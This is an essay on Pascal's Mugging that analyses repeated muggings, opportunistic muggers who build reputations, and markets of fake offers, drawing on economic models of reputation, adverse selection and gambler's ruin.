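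*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to produce any amount. Pascal mainly doubts that the magic exists, and he has no obvious reason to doubt it more when the promised amount is larger. One reader answered that Pascal's credence clearly does depend on the promise, since he would give the mugger about an 80 per cent chance of performing an easy card trick. The reply was that an ordinary card trick needs no magic.

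Both sides have a point. The chance that a stranger will pay out of his own pocket falls quickly as the sum grows, because his money is limited. The chance that he will pay by magic may be tiny, but it may also stay nearly constant as the sum grows, which would put a floor under Pascal's credence. However low a fixed floor is, a large enough promise makes the expected gain exceed what Pascal hands over. Each failure lowers the floor, but as with the doubling prizes, the mugger can raise his promises faster than the floor falls.

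*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends credence that shrinks in proportion to an act's possible effects. Part of its argument is that refusing the mugger is obviously not irrational, and that shrinking credence seems the most promising way to justify refusing. That may be a good reason for a philosopher to look for such a rule, but it is a poor reason for Pascal to believe that the mugger is lying, since the mugger's honesty does not depend on what would be convenient for decision theory.

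### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal gets into this trouble. He first sets his credence in a promise of x happy days at 1 divided by 10^6 × (x + 1,000), so no promise can be worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2^x colleagues to silently promise x days whenever he would have promised x days. Pascal gives this story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but the expected days, summed over all the promises the mugger might make, still grow without limit.

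Pascal changes his formula so that his credence falls exponentially with x, and this works. But the mugger asks why he didn't use that formula before. Pascal admits that his only reason for it is that it lets him keep his wallet. If the Boss turns out to have still greater powers, Pascal will have to change the formula again.

A stranger rescues Pascal by pointing out that he might also be rewarded for refusing. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days because he kept his wallet. The mugger has drawn attention to one set of remote possibilities and left out an equally likely set. If every reward for paying has a match among the rewards for refusing, Pascal can ignore both sets because they cancel out, not because they are improbable. He still has to count a small chance that a car journey will worsen the climate, because that chance has no such match.

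Repetition at first strengthens this argument. If Pascal has paid 100 times and received nothing, he has evidence against the rewards for paying and none against the rewards for refusing, so the balance favours refusal. But once he has also refused 100 times and received nothing, that advantage disappears, and an agent that relied only on the matching might have no reason to prefer either option.

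The matching also has to be very close, since with stakes this large any remaining difference could decide the matter. *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* warns that people who use one strange possibility to cancel another may end up doubting ordinary choices. Suppose a friend gives you a lottery ticket with one chance in 10 million of winning 50 million dollars, so it is worth 5 dollars in expectation. You might worry that we live in a simulation whose makers dislike gambling and will punish you for keeping the ticket. They might reward gamblers instead, but you may not be sure the two possibilities are equally likely.

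### How many muggings to expect

Some writers argue that the agent should consider how often it will face such offers. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Kaj Sotala imagines a promise to create 10^100 happy lives, which you give a probability of 10^−21 of being kept. If you accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, you would accept about 1.9 billion of them, and the probability that none of the promises would be kept is 0.999999999998.

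Sotala argues that this undermines the usual defence of expected value, which relies on the law of large numbers. He proposes ignoring any probability so small that you would expect the event to happen less than once in your life. Suppose you have 1,000 units of time. His rule would ignore an action that takes 3 units and has an astronomical expected utility but succeeds only once in 100 trillion attempts, because you could try it 333 times and would almost certainly never succeed. It would fully count an action that takes 5 units, has an expected utility of 20 and succeeds once in 100 attempts, because you could try it 200 times and expect two successes.

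Sotala concedes that a threshold of one event per lifetime is probably too high, because people who followed it would not wear seat belts. A reader added that if an unhealthy diet gave you one chance in a million of catching each of a million diseases, you would ignore each disease taken separately but not the risk of catching at least one. The same reader proposed an "Inverse Lottery", which exploits the rule much as Gwern's friend was exploited with the twenty-sided die. Of 10,000 ticket holders, 9,999 receive a dollar and one has to pay 20,000 dollars, so the organiser makes 10,001 dollars.

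Another reader defended Sotala by arguing that small everyday risks add up over a lifetime, so a policy of heeding them usually leaves people better off, while a policy of paying muggers almost never does. That is a fair reason for mortals to treat the two differently, but an agent that lives forever can face as many muggings as it likes. At one deal a second, it can expect its first success after about 32 trillion years, if the credence of 10^−21 is accurate and the deals are independent. Under Sotala's rule, this agent can't dismiss any positive probability as too small.

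The agent would also need enough money to keep paying until it received something. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* considered someone who owned all the money in the world and paid ten dollars each time for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a payout. This person would still be about 94 per cent likely to run out of money before receiving anything.

The Kelly criterion, a rule gamblers use for this problem, sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. A comment on *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* points out that this stake is never a larger share of your wealth than your probability of winning. For the offer of 10 million dollars for 5, with a one-in-a-million probability of winning, the best stake is one two-millionth of your wealth. Five dollars is therefore the right stake for someone with 10 million dollars and far too much for most people.

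The rule is much less helpful against threats. In another comment, a mugger demands 90 per cent of the victim's wealth and threatens to take practically everything if the victim refuses. Someone who follows the Kelly criterion gives so much weight to losing almost everything that they pay even if their credence in the threat is one in a trillion.

An agent with limited money can also refuse to pay because a later mugger might offer more. One LessWrong reader pointed out that this reason applies to every later mugger too, so the agent may accept the argument for paying but never pay anyone. An agent with unlimited money can't refuse for this reason.

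Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written about the problem on LessWrong, treats the number of muggings as decisive. He describes an "unlosing" agent that has no fixed utility function. It starts with untidy preferences and one overriding rule: never to lose anything pointlessly. Suppose it is in San Francisco and prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. It might take a taxi to Oakland and another to San Jose, but it would then notice that returning to San Francisco would complete a circle, and stay in San Jose.

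A more forward-looking agent also considers the choices it expects to face. If it expects only a few thousand muggings, it refuses them all, since it would almost certainly get nothing by paying. If it sees a significant risk of 3^^^^3 independent muggings and its credence in each is greater than one in 3^^^^3, it pays every time, relying on the law of large numbers. In effect, its utility has an upper limit in a world with few muggings but not in one with enormously many.

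Armstrong and SebastianG give opposite advice about a few thousand muggings. SebastianG thinks a rich agent can afford to pay them, while Armstrong's agent can refuse them all without violating any rule it cares about.

A reader objected that the muggings would not be independent, because the agent is unsure of the true odds, and if they are hopeless the first time, they are probably hopeless every time. Suppose the agent is 99.99 per cent sure that muggers never deliver. It would then expect, with the same probability, to have received nothing even after 3^^^^3 muggings. Repetition averages out only luck, so it would not help if the agent were wrong to think that muggers are sometimes honest.

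## A mugger who pays often enough to be believed

The muggers in the last section never kept their promises. An opportunist keeps his when he gains by it, which can make the agent more trusting. SebastianG's third claim is that opportunists would learn to keep the probabilities "within bounds". Economists have studied the same behaviour in advisers, borrowers and sellers. Their models apply to an agent that counts every payment as a loss, but not to one that can pay without giving anything up.

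### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed how someone decides whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains by deceiving. Both would claim to be friends, so only the person's record counts. An enemy therefore gives accurate information while little depends on it, then lies when something important enough comes up. The lie exposes him, so he can profit from it only once and has to choose the moment well. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation.

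The paper also models loans that start small and grow. Like Pascal's mugger, the borrower asks for money now and promises to return more later.

Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through an example adapted from the economists Kreps and Wilson, in which a board appoints a chairman for each of five terms. A dull candidate is certain to be worth 0.5 to the board. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he sincerely likes its policy. Otherwise he is an impostor who prefers a different one. For a single term, the board would appoint the dull candidate.

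With five terms, there is an equilibrium in which the board appoints the effective candidate for the first four, whether he is sincere or an impostor. The impostor follows the board's policy for three terms, then tosses a coin to decide whether to follow it in the fourth. If he does, the board's credence that he is sincere rises from one third to one half. The two candidates now look equally good to the board, so it tosses a coin to choose between them for the fifth term. If it appoints the impostor, he does as he likes.

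In office, the impostor gets 3 units of utility a term from his own policy and 2 from the board's. Out of office, he gets 1. If he followed his own policy in the first term, he would get 3 that term and 1 in each of the remaining four, a total of 7. By pretending, he can expect 10. Salonen and Wiberg conclude that "maintaining reputation is costly, but profitable". The board also benefits from the pretence, expecting about 4.2 over the five terms, compared with 3.3 if it had known from the start which type it was dealing with.

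### Starting small

The board could not vary how much each term mattered, but people who distrust each other can often vary how much is at stake in each exchange. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms in rich countries that test an unknown supplier in a poorer country with a small order.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) uses a more general model, in which two partners are each unsure whether the other is good or bad. A good partner wants to cooperate as long as the other does, while a bad one wants to betray the other for a gain, which hurts the victim and ends the partnership. Together they choose how much is at stake over time. If they start with low stakes and raise them gradually, an early betrayal does little damage, and two good partners can cooperate forever.

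In Watson's companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners fix in advance how the stakes will change over time. Bad partners then reveal themselves quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. If the partners can renegotiate the stakes as they go, bad partners reveal themselves more slowly.

People seem to see the value of starting small without any theory. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had subjects play two rounds of a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players could decide how to divide the stakes between the rounds, and they tended to put less in the first, which was also the most profitable arrangement.

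### A mugging in two rounds

To see what an opportunist would do, suppose a mugger makes two offers. He first asks for 10 dollars and promises 60 in return, then asks for 100 and promises 200. The agent has credence 0.1 that the mugger is honest and will always deliver. Otherwise, he is an opportunist who wants to finish with as much money as possible. Both sides value every dollar equally and know all these numbers.

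An opportunist will certainly default in round two, because there is no later round to protect. The agent should therefore pay the 100 dollars only if its credence that the mugger is honest is at least one half. In round one, its break-even credence in delivery is 10/60, or one sixth. If only honest muggers delivered, the chance of delivery would be 0.1, which is too low to justify a single deal.

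If the opportunist always delivered in round one, the agent would learn nothing from delivery, so its credence would stay at 0.1 and it would refuse the second offer. He would have spent 60 dollars for nothing, so he would rather default. If he always defaulted in round one, delivery would prove that a mugger was honest, and the agent would certainly accept the second offer. An opportunist who delivered would then make 10 − 60 + 100 = 50 dollars, more than the 10 he gets by defaulting.

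Since neither policy is stable, he has to randomise. In equilibrium he delivers with probability 1/9. The total probability of delivery in round one is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2

The 0.2 probability of delivery is above one sixth, so the agent pays and gains 0.2 × 60 − 10 = 2 dollars on average. Half of the muggers who deliver are honest, so after a delivery the agent's credence that the mugger is honest is 0.1/0.2 = 1/2, exactly what it needs for round two.

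The agent is now indifferent about the second offer, and in equilibrium it accepts with probability 0.6. An opportunist who delivers in round one therefore expects 10 − 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 10 dollars, the same as he gets by defaulting immediately. Neither he nor the agent has a reason to change policy.

| What happens | Probability | Agent's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger defaults in round one | 0.80 | −$10 |
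| He delivers, and the agent refuses round two | 0.08 | +$50 |
| He delivers twice | 0.06 | +$150 |
| He delivers once and then defaults | 0.06 | −$50 |

This gives SebastianG's third claim a precise meaning. If the opportunist delivered more often, the agent's credence after a delivery would fall below one half and the agent would refuse. If he delivered less often, the credence would rise above one half and the agent would always accept, so he would want to deliver more. The credence therefore stays at one half, the break-even level. When the agent accepts the second offer, it is equally likely to win or lose 100 dollars, which is one step of the kind of random walk SebastianG has in mind.

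Eight opportunists in nine default at the first chance, after which the agent knows they are opportunists and never deals with them again. Only the ninth pays in order to be believed. The agent's probability of 0.6 is also slightly odd, since any other would serve it equally well if the opportunist's behaviour stayed the same. The agent needs to use 0.6 because the opportunist would otherwise change his behaviour.

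The agent could also use the stakes to test whether a mugger is honest. Suppose it limits the second offer to a price of 50 dollars and a prize of 100. No opportunist will spend 60 dollars in round one to collect 50 in round two, so only honest muggers deliver in round one. The agent loses 4 dollars on average in that round, but one time in ten it finds an honest mugger and makes 50 dollars from him in round two. Its expected gain over both rounds is 1 dollar, which is less than the 2 dollars it expected when the second offer was large enough for some opportunists to deliver as well.

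### Twenty rounds and a profit of one dollar

With more rounds, a mugger can start from much less trust. An agent that considers only one deal would need a credence of at least one half in the mugger's honesty to pay 1 dollar for a prize of 2. Now suppose there are twenty offers, each at twice the price of the one before, and the prize is always twice the price. Even if the agent's credence is only one in a million, there is an equilibrium in which it pays the first dollar.

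The argument works backwards from the twentieth and last offer, which the agent accepts if its credence in the mugger's honesty is at least one half. For the nineteenth, a quarter is enough, because enough opportunists will deliver to bring the total chance of delivery up to one half. The required credence keeps halving with each earlier offer, to an eighth for the eighteenth and eventually 1 in 1,048,576 for the first.

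The opportunist is willing to deliver because the price of the next offer repays each prize he hands over. He takes 1 dollar, pays out 2, takes 2, pays out 4, takes 4, and so on. Each time he collects, he is 1 dollar ahead. If he reaches the twentieth offer and defaults on a promise of more than a million dollars, his total profit is still 1 dollar. The dealings have a one in 500,000 chance of lasting that long, and half of the muggers who get that far are honest.

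In the two-round mugging, too, the opportunist's expected profit was only the first price. Being believed later is valuable to him, but in both cases the deliveries cost him all of that value.

### Records that prove nothing

An ideal agent learns from a delivery only if an opportunist might have defaulted. Suppose that in the two-round mugging the agent begins with a credence of 0.6 that the mugger is honest. That is already high enough for the agent to pay the 100 dollars in round two after a delivery, and every opportunist knows this, so they all deliver in round one. The agent's credence therefore stays at 0.6 after the delivery, and would stay there even after a thousand such deliveries.

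*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) shows how long a record of past behaviour can remain uninformative. In its model, an adviser knows the facts and a decision-maker acts on what he tells her, but she may secretly want a different outcome than he does. If she ever acts on this bias, he stops telling her the truth, so a biased decision-maker has a reason to behave as if she were unbiased.

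In one of their examples there are ten decisions, and the adviser starts with a credence of 0.1 that the decision-maker is unbiased. For the first six decisions, she does what he wants whether or not she is biased, so his credence stays at 0.1. From the seventh decision on, she sometimes doesn't do what he wants if she is biased, so doing it is evidence that she is unbiased. His credence rises to 0.125, then 0.25, and reaches 0.5 just before the last decision. At 0.5 he is only just willing to tell her the truth, and if she is biased, she then betrays him.

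The stakes in this example quadruple with each decision, so the last decision accounts for about three quarters of the total. Atakan and colleagues find that the stakes must grow this way when the possible bias is large, because a biased decision-maker will resist temptation today only if she has much more to gain tomorrow. Like the agent in the two-round mugging, the adviser prefers not to expose her at the beginning, since even a biased decision-maker usually serves him well while she pretends to be unbiased.

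An uninformative record is less worrying than it sounds, because the agent cares about honesty only as a guide to whether the mugger will deliver. If every opportunist would deliver today, the agent can safely pay today, although it learns nothing that would help it decide tomorrow. The agent distrusts a promise only if it expects opportunists to break it, and in that case keeping the promise is good evidence of honesty.

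*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) uses this fact to show that honesty is usually profitable for a patient firm. The firm announces the quality of its product to a series of customers, each of whom buys at most once and can see whether the firm kept its word in the past. Each time a customer disbelieves the firm and it keeps its word, later customers trust it more, so a firm that always keeps its word can be disbelieved only a limited number of times.

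When a mugger asks for 10 dollars and promises 60, the agent refuses only if it puts the chance of delivery below one sixth. A delivery would then raise its credence in his honesty more than sixfold. If that credence started at one in a thousand, three such deliveries would raise it above 0.2, and the agent would have to accept the next offer. But the agent would have refused to pay before each delivery, so the mugger would have to give away 180 dollars.

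The result also requires some uncertainty about what the firm can do, for instance because a contractor is occasionally ill. Without this uncertainty, customers may take any promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty. Honest and opportunistic firms then both promise and deliver low quality, and nobody buys or learns which firms are honest.

### What it costs to stay credible

Suppose the mugger keeps asking for 10 dollars and promising 60 in return, forever. For his record to keep the agent's credence at the break-even level, he has to pay one time in six. Over six rounds he then takes in 60 dollars and pays out 60 on average, so he makes no profit. He makes no profit on any other offer either, because the break-even credence times the prize always equals the price. If he pays less often, an agent that knows his rate of payment will refuse.

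In the two-round mugging, the opportunist expects to make 10 dollars and the agent expects to make 2. The deals only move money between the mugger and the agent, so these gains must come from the honest mugger's losses. An honest mugger loses 50 dollars in round one and an expected 60 in round two, because the agent accepts his second offer with probability 0.6. The mugger has a one in ten chance of being honest, so these losses average 11 dollars. The agent gets 2 of those dollars, and the opportunist gets the other 9, since he expects to make 10 and turns up nine times in ten.

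If the agent were certain that the mugger was an opportunist, the mugger would make nothing. He could always keep the agent's first payment and disappear, so he would follow another plan only if it brought him at least as much. Since his gain is the agent's loss, the agent would do better to refuse from the start. Planning a final default is therefore profitable only while the agent thinks the mugger might be honest.

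The mugger does best if the agent trusts him more than his conduct justifies. The agent that began with a credence of 0.6 lets him make 50 dollars instead of 10.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies a different source of unearned trust: undetected lies. An online seller of refurbished phones has a public score that rises when he admits that a phone is faulty and falls when a buyer catches him in a lie. Undetected lies don't change it. Suppose he lies about half of his faulty phones and buyers detect one lie in five. For every 100 faulty phones, the record shows 50 honest admissions and 10 lies, so his score settles around 83 per cent even though he is honest only half the time.

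If the score adjusts slowly, no strategy earns the mugger more than holding it at a single well-chosen level, which is close to what SebastianG imagines opportunists doing. He earns no more by building up the score and then spending it in a burst of lying, like Sobel's enemy. (Repeating that cycle is more profitable if demand is seasonal, since the seller can lie when there are most buyers.) However, Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that managing the score benefits the seller only because buyers take it at face value. If buyers know how many lies go undetected and correct for it, as an ideal agent would, the seller does best by either always telling the truth or always lying.

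A mugger can also profit by keeping his promises if the prize costs him less than it is worth to the agent. Suppose he still charges 10 dollars for something that the agent values at 60, but he can supply it for 4, so he makes 6 dollars on every deal. Defaulting would save him 4 dollars once but lose him the agent's custom, so he keeps his word as long as there is at least a 40 per cent chance of another deal each time. This is ordinary trade, and the agent has no reason to want protection from it because it gains 50 dollars a round.

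### Forgiving a broken promise

All these agents stop dealing with anyone who has defaulted. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that people would carry out a threat to do this. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker meet repeatedly, and both know that their interests differ. The decision-maker could keep the adviser honest by threatening to ignore him forever after one lie. But once the adviser has lied, both would be better off starting again, and if the adviser expects this, the threat does not deter him.

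They prove that a decision-maker whose agreements must survive renegotiation cannot get close to the best result an unforgiving rule would secure. The decision-maker and the adviser can still reach an efficient compromise. The adviser might tell the truth while the decision-maker gives up some of the advantage, or the adviser might exaggerate a little while the decision-maker knowingly goes along with it. Similarly, a customer in a long relationship with a seller might pay slightly too much, or occasionally buy something that isn't quite right.

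The difficulty arises with the shopkeeper, who spends 4 dollars making something worth 60. If he defaults once and apologises, the agent loses 50 dollars a round by refusing to forgive him. An ideal agent may therefore put up with some cheating from people it gains by dealing with. The two-round mugging doesn't raise this difficulty, because refusing a proven opportunist is in the agent's interest. Only money changes hands, so no new agreement could leave both the agent and the mugger better off.

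### When a wild promise is cheaper

An opportunist will pay to be believed only if he has no cheaper way to get the agent's money. In the two-round mugging, he had to hand over 60 dollars to raise the agent's credence in his honesty from 0.1 to 0.5. That makes his next promise worth five times as much to the agent. But if the agent has unbounded utility and finds a larger prize no harder to believe, he can get the same result for free by promising five times as much.

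Keeping a small promise also gives little reason to believe a promise like the one Bostrom's mugger made to Pascal. A man who hands over 60 dollars shows that he is willing to keep his word when he can, but not that he has magical powers.

SebastianG's third claim therefore depends on the second. If wild promises make the agent stop dealing, opportunists have to make modest offers and keep some of them. But they have no reason to make modest offers if the agent keeps paying as the promised prizes double.

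## Fake offers that multiply until accepting gains nothing

An opportunist pays to build a record only if he expects to meet the agent again. A stranger making a single offer has no record to protect, though he may still be honest. *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a LessWrong post, describes a mugging as either an honest opportunity, like a lottery ticket, or an attempt to exploit the agent, like an email from a Nigerian prince. Most people have some skill at telling the two apart, but how to formalise that skill is unclear. One approach is to ask how many frauds are worth attempting.

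SebastianG's fourth claim is that the agent will look for equilibria in which its gains and losses form a random walk. A market of one-off offers has an equilibrium like this that nobody has to plan.

### One honest offer among a thousand

Suppose one honest stranger a day offers the agent 5,000 dollars tomorrow for 5 dollars today. Fraudsters can make the same offer, and each fake costs them 50 cents in time and materials. The agent values every dollar equally and knows how many offers there are, but cannot tell the honest one from the fakes. The agent never deals with the same stranger twice.

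The agent's break-even credence is 5 divided by 5,000, or one in 1,000. If there are 499 fakes a day, one offer in 500 is honest and each is worth 10 dollars to the agent, so it accepts them all. Each fake earns a profit of 4.50 dollars, which attracts more fraudsters. If there are 1,999 fakes, each offer is worth 2.50 dollars, so the agent refuses them all. Each fake loses 50 cents, and fraudsters leave. The number settles at 999 fakes for each honest offer, where each offer is worth exactly its 5-dollar price.

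At that point accepting and refusing both have an expected gain of zero, so the agent is indifferent between them, and in equilibrium it accepts 10 per cent of offers at random. A fake then brings in 5 dollars one time in ten, or 50 cents on average, which is what it costs to make, so no fraudster would gain by joining or leaving. The agent can't do better by changing its policy either.

As in the two-round mugging, the agent's exact rate of acceptance matters only because it affects what the other side does. If the agent accepted 20 per cent of offers, each fake would make an average profit of 50 cents, and more fakes would appear. The agent's choices also have to be unpredictable, because a fraudster who could tell when it was going to accept would save his 50 cents the rest of the time. Herley points out in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that fraudsters incur a cost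 for every target who yields nothing, and here nine fakes in ten yield nothing.

### Where the honest stranger's money goes

On an average day, the agent accepts 100 of the 1,000 offers, and it accepts the honest one on one day in ten.

| | Receives | Spends | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $500.00 | $500.00 | $0 |
| 999 fraudsters | $499.50 | $499.50 | $0 |
| Honest stranger | $0.50 | $500.00 | −$499.50 |

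The honest stranger gives away $499.50 a day, but the whole amount goes into making fake offers, so neither the agent nor the fraudsters end up richer.

The fraudsters cost the agent the value of the honest offers, which is much more than the money they take. Its accounts show no loss, but without the fakes it would accept the honest offer every day and gain 4,995 dollars.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this kind of loss in the used car market, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 on average to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. The same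 thing happens at any other price, so nobody sells a car. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money buyers lose to cheats.

The good cars disappear from Akerlof's market, but the honest stranger keeps coming however often the agent turns him away. The two markets would be more alike if he gave up unless the agent accepted at least one offer in five. Every fake is profitable at that acceptance rate, so fakes would multiply until the agent refused everything. The honest stranger would then leave only fakes behind, and all trade would stop.

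Something similar seems to have happened among thieves selling stolen credit card numbers. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio studied the online chat channels where these numbers were advertised. Some sellers, known as rippers, took the money and delivered nothing. Asking prices could be as low as 50 cents for a card with thousands of dollars available. At that price, a buyer needs only a one in 4,000 chance of getting 2,000 dollars to break even, which suggests that buyers trusted these sellers very little. The numbers were also hard to turn into cash, so distrust may not be the whole explanation. Herley and Florêncio describe the rippers as a tax on every deal, which thieves could avoid by trading repeatedly with partners who had delivered before.

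### Cheaper fakes and larger prizes

The equilibrium rate of acceptance is the cost of a fake divided by the price. Changing the cost has some unexpected effects.

| Cost of one fake | Offers accepted | Fakes per day | Fraudsters' total takings | Agent's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1% | 999 | $49.95 | $0 |
| $0.50 | 10% | 999 | $499.50 | $0 |
| $2.50 | 50% | 999 | $2,497.50 | $0 |
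| More than $5 | 100% | 0 | $0 | $4,995 |

Making fakes more expensive doesn't help the agent until they cost fraudsters more than the agent pays for an offer, at which point fakes disappear. When fakes become cheaper, fraudsters take less in total because the agent accepts fewer offers.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, reached the same conclusion about phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into revealing their passwords. They modeled phishing as a fishing ground open to anyone. Each dollar one phisher steals leaves less for the others, so phishers keep joining until the average one earns only what he could earn elsewhere. If phishing becomes easier, people with worse alternatives join, the stock of easy victims shrinks further, and total takings fall. A large volume of phishing emails is therefore a sign that phishing pays badly.

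Their evidence was indirect. They estimated that public figures for phishing losses were as much as fifty times too high, and noted that PayPal's security chief did not rank phishing among the company's five largest sources of loss. They also discussed cases where the balance fails. English privateers made unusually high profits from Spanish and French ships in the 1620s, and newcomers took up to four years to compete those profits away. In a gold rush, people keep digging at a loss because each hopes to be the lucky one. If fraudsters are as hopeful as prospectors, there will be more than 999 fakes for each honest offer, and the agent should refuse every offer.

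Raising the prize does not help the agent. If the honest stranger promises 5 million dollars instead of 5,000, fraudsters copy him until there are 999,999 fakes for each honest offer. The thousandfold rise in the prize therefore reduces the agent's credence in an offer by the same factor. Gwern wanted credence to shrink in exactly this proportion but lacked a good reason for it to. Free entry by fraudsters is such a reason, because larger promises attract more imitators.

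Robin Hanson's leverage penalty has the same effect. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky finds it odd to ignore the number of lives a mugger claims to save, although he has no better rule to suggest. Ignoring the number is less odd in a market full of fake offers, because anyone can write a larger number as easily as a smaller one.

But the number of fraudsters is limited. If each of the world's 8 billion people could make one fake offer a day, the agent's credence that an offer is real would never fall below about one in 8 billion, as long as one honest stranger was among them. The agent would then pay 5 dollars every time for any promise of more than about 40 billion dollars. Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 lives are far beyond that threshold. To refuse such an offer, the agent has to doubt that an honest mugger of this kind exists at all, and it can't work out how strongly to doubt this by counting fraudsters.

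### Zero drift is not a smooth path

The running total in SebastianG's random walk has to be the net transfer, which is everything the agent has received from muggers minus everything it has paid them. The contents of the purse can't be used, because an infinite purse holds as many notes after a payment as before.

Each accepted offer lowers this total by 5 dollars with probability 0.999 and raises it by 4,995 dollars with probability 0.001. The average change is zero, so the walk has no drift, and the best forecast of tomorrow's total is today's. This is the sense in which the agent's deals are fair, but a fair series of deals can still go badly for a long time. The agent accepts 500 offers in about five days, with these possible results:

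| Prizes received | Probability | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | −$2,500 |
| One | 30% | +$2,500 |
| Two | 8% | +$7,500 |
| Three or more | 1% | +$12,500 or more |

The 61 per cent is 0.999 raised to the power of 500. So the agent is more likely than not to have paid 2,500 dollars and received nothing, even though it has made no mistake. Similarly, *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the St Petersburg gamble has a three-in-four chance of paying no more than 4 dollars, despite its infinite expected value.

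As the agent accepts more deals, its average result per deal approaches zero, but its total typically moves further from the starting point. The typical distance grows with the square root of the number of deals, from about 3,500 dollars after 500 deals to about 158,000 after a million, which takes the agent 27 years. The total will eventually fall below any given figure and eventually return to its starting point, but the average wait is infinite.

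The agent also can't easily tell from its accounts whether the walk is fair. Suppose there are 1,052 fakes for each honest offer, so the agent loses about 25 cents on every deal and receives prizes about 5 per cent less often than it would if the walk were fair. It receives only one prize every ten days or so, and after eleven years chance alone could easily make its count of prizes 5 per cent too high or too low. The agent therefore has to work out how many fakes there are from what they cost and what they earn, as SebastianG's ideal reasoner presumably would.

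### Outlasting the other side

An unlimited purse has one clear advantage in a fair game, which is that its owner cannot go broke. Suppose a mugger with m dollars and an agent with M dollars bet one dollar at a time on a fair coin until one of them has everything. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler’s Ruin*, gives a short derivation of their chances. Let r be the probability that the mugger is ruined. He loses m dollars with probability r and wins M dollars with probability 1 − r. Every bet is fair, so his expected gain over the whole game is zero:

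(1 − r) × M − r × m = 0, and therefore r = M / (M + m)

If the mugger has 100 dollars and the agent has 900, the mugger is ruined with probability 900/1,000, or 90 per cent, and the game lasts 100 × 900 = 90,000 bets on average. If the agent has 9,900 dollars, the probability rises to 99 per cent, and it approaches 1 as the agent's money grows without limit. An agent with unlimited money will therefore almost surely take everything the mugger has, although no single bet favours the agent.

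A vast but finite fortune does not give this security against an endless supply of opponents. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, a textbook chapter, quotes a casino owner who thought he could remove the house's advantage from his roulette wheels and still prosper, because customers would keep playing until they had lost everything. The chapter leaves readers to decide whether he would stay in business, but he would eventually go broke if customers kept coming. Suppose the casino starts with 900 dollars and each customer brings 100. It outlasts the first customer with probability 900/1,000 and then has 1,000 dollars, so it outlasts the second with probability 1,000/1,100. Multiplying these fractions gives a probability of 900/(900 + 100N) of outlasting N customers, which is one half for nine customers and approaches zero as more arrive. An agent with a billion dollars would have an even chance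 of outlasting 10 million such opponents.

If the bets are slightly unfair, a large fortune helps even less. Norton considers a gambler who has 50 dollars and wants 100. At fair odds, the chance of ruin is one half. At American roulette, where the gambler loses an average of about 5 cents per dollar bet, the chance of ruin is 99.5 per cent. That chance hardly changes if the gambler starts with more money and still tries to win 50 dollars. An agent that faces 1,052 fakes instead of 999 also loses, on average, about 5 per cent of what it stakes.

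The rich agent's advantage in coin tosses doesn't carry over to muggings. The formula assumes that both sides pay what they owe, but a mugger promises more than he owns and defaults. A fraudster who offers 5,000 dollars may have only the 50 cents that the fake cost him. He can lose those 50 cents, but the agent can never win the prize from him, however long it plays, so all its prizes must come from honest strangers.

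Hiller and Hasan's mugger presents this as a point in his favour. Pascal has just come from St Petersburg, where the people running the coin game showed him stacks of cash before he played. The mugger shows him nothing, and says the only risk is that the mugger might not keep his promise. He adds that the offer can stand permanently, so Pascal could send 1,000 livres whenever he liked. But a standing offer costs almost nothing to make, and the equilibrium rate of acceptance is the cost of a fake divided by the price, so the agent should almost never accept such offers.

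Akerlof mentions guarantees as a remedy for markets like these. If each mugger had to leave 5,000 dollars with a trustee before making his offer, he could no longer default, and there would be no more fake offers. This works for money prizes of ordinary size, but Bostrom's mugger promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days and has nothing he could deposit to guarantee them.

### If paying costs nothing

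The market stays in balance only if the agent minds losing 5 dollars, and SebastianG's first claim is that an agent with unlimited resources does not mind.

Suppose the honest stranger offers something money cannot buy, such as a cure for a patient no doctor can help. An agent that gives up nothing by paying has a break-even credence of zero, so it accepts every offer. Each fake offer makes a profit of 4.50 dollars however many there are, so fraudsters keep arriving. The agent's credence in each offer keeps falling, but the agent never has a reason to stop paying. At a million offers a day, it pays out 5 million dollars daily. An opportunist who meets the agent repeatedly never needs to deliver either, because the agent will pay however little it trusts him.

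The first and fourth claims therefore cannot both be true of the same agent. If payments cost the agent nothing, no number of fake offers will make it indifferent between accepting and refusing, and its net transfers will fall steadily.

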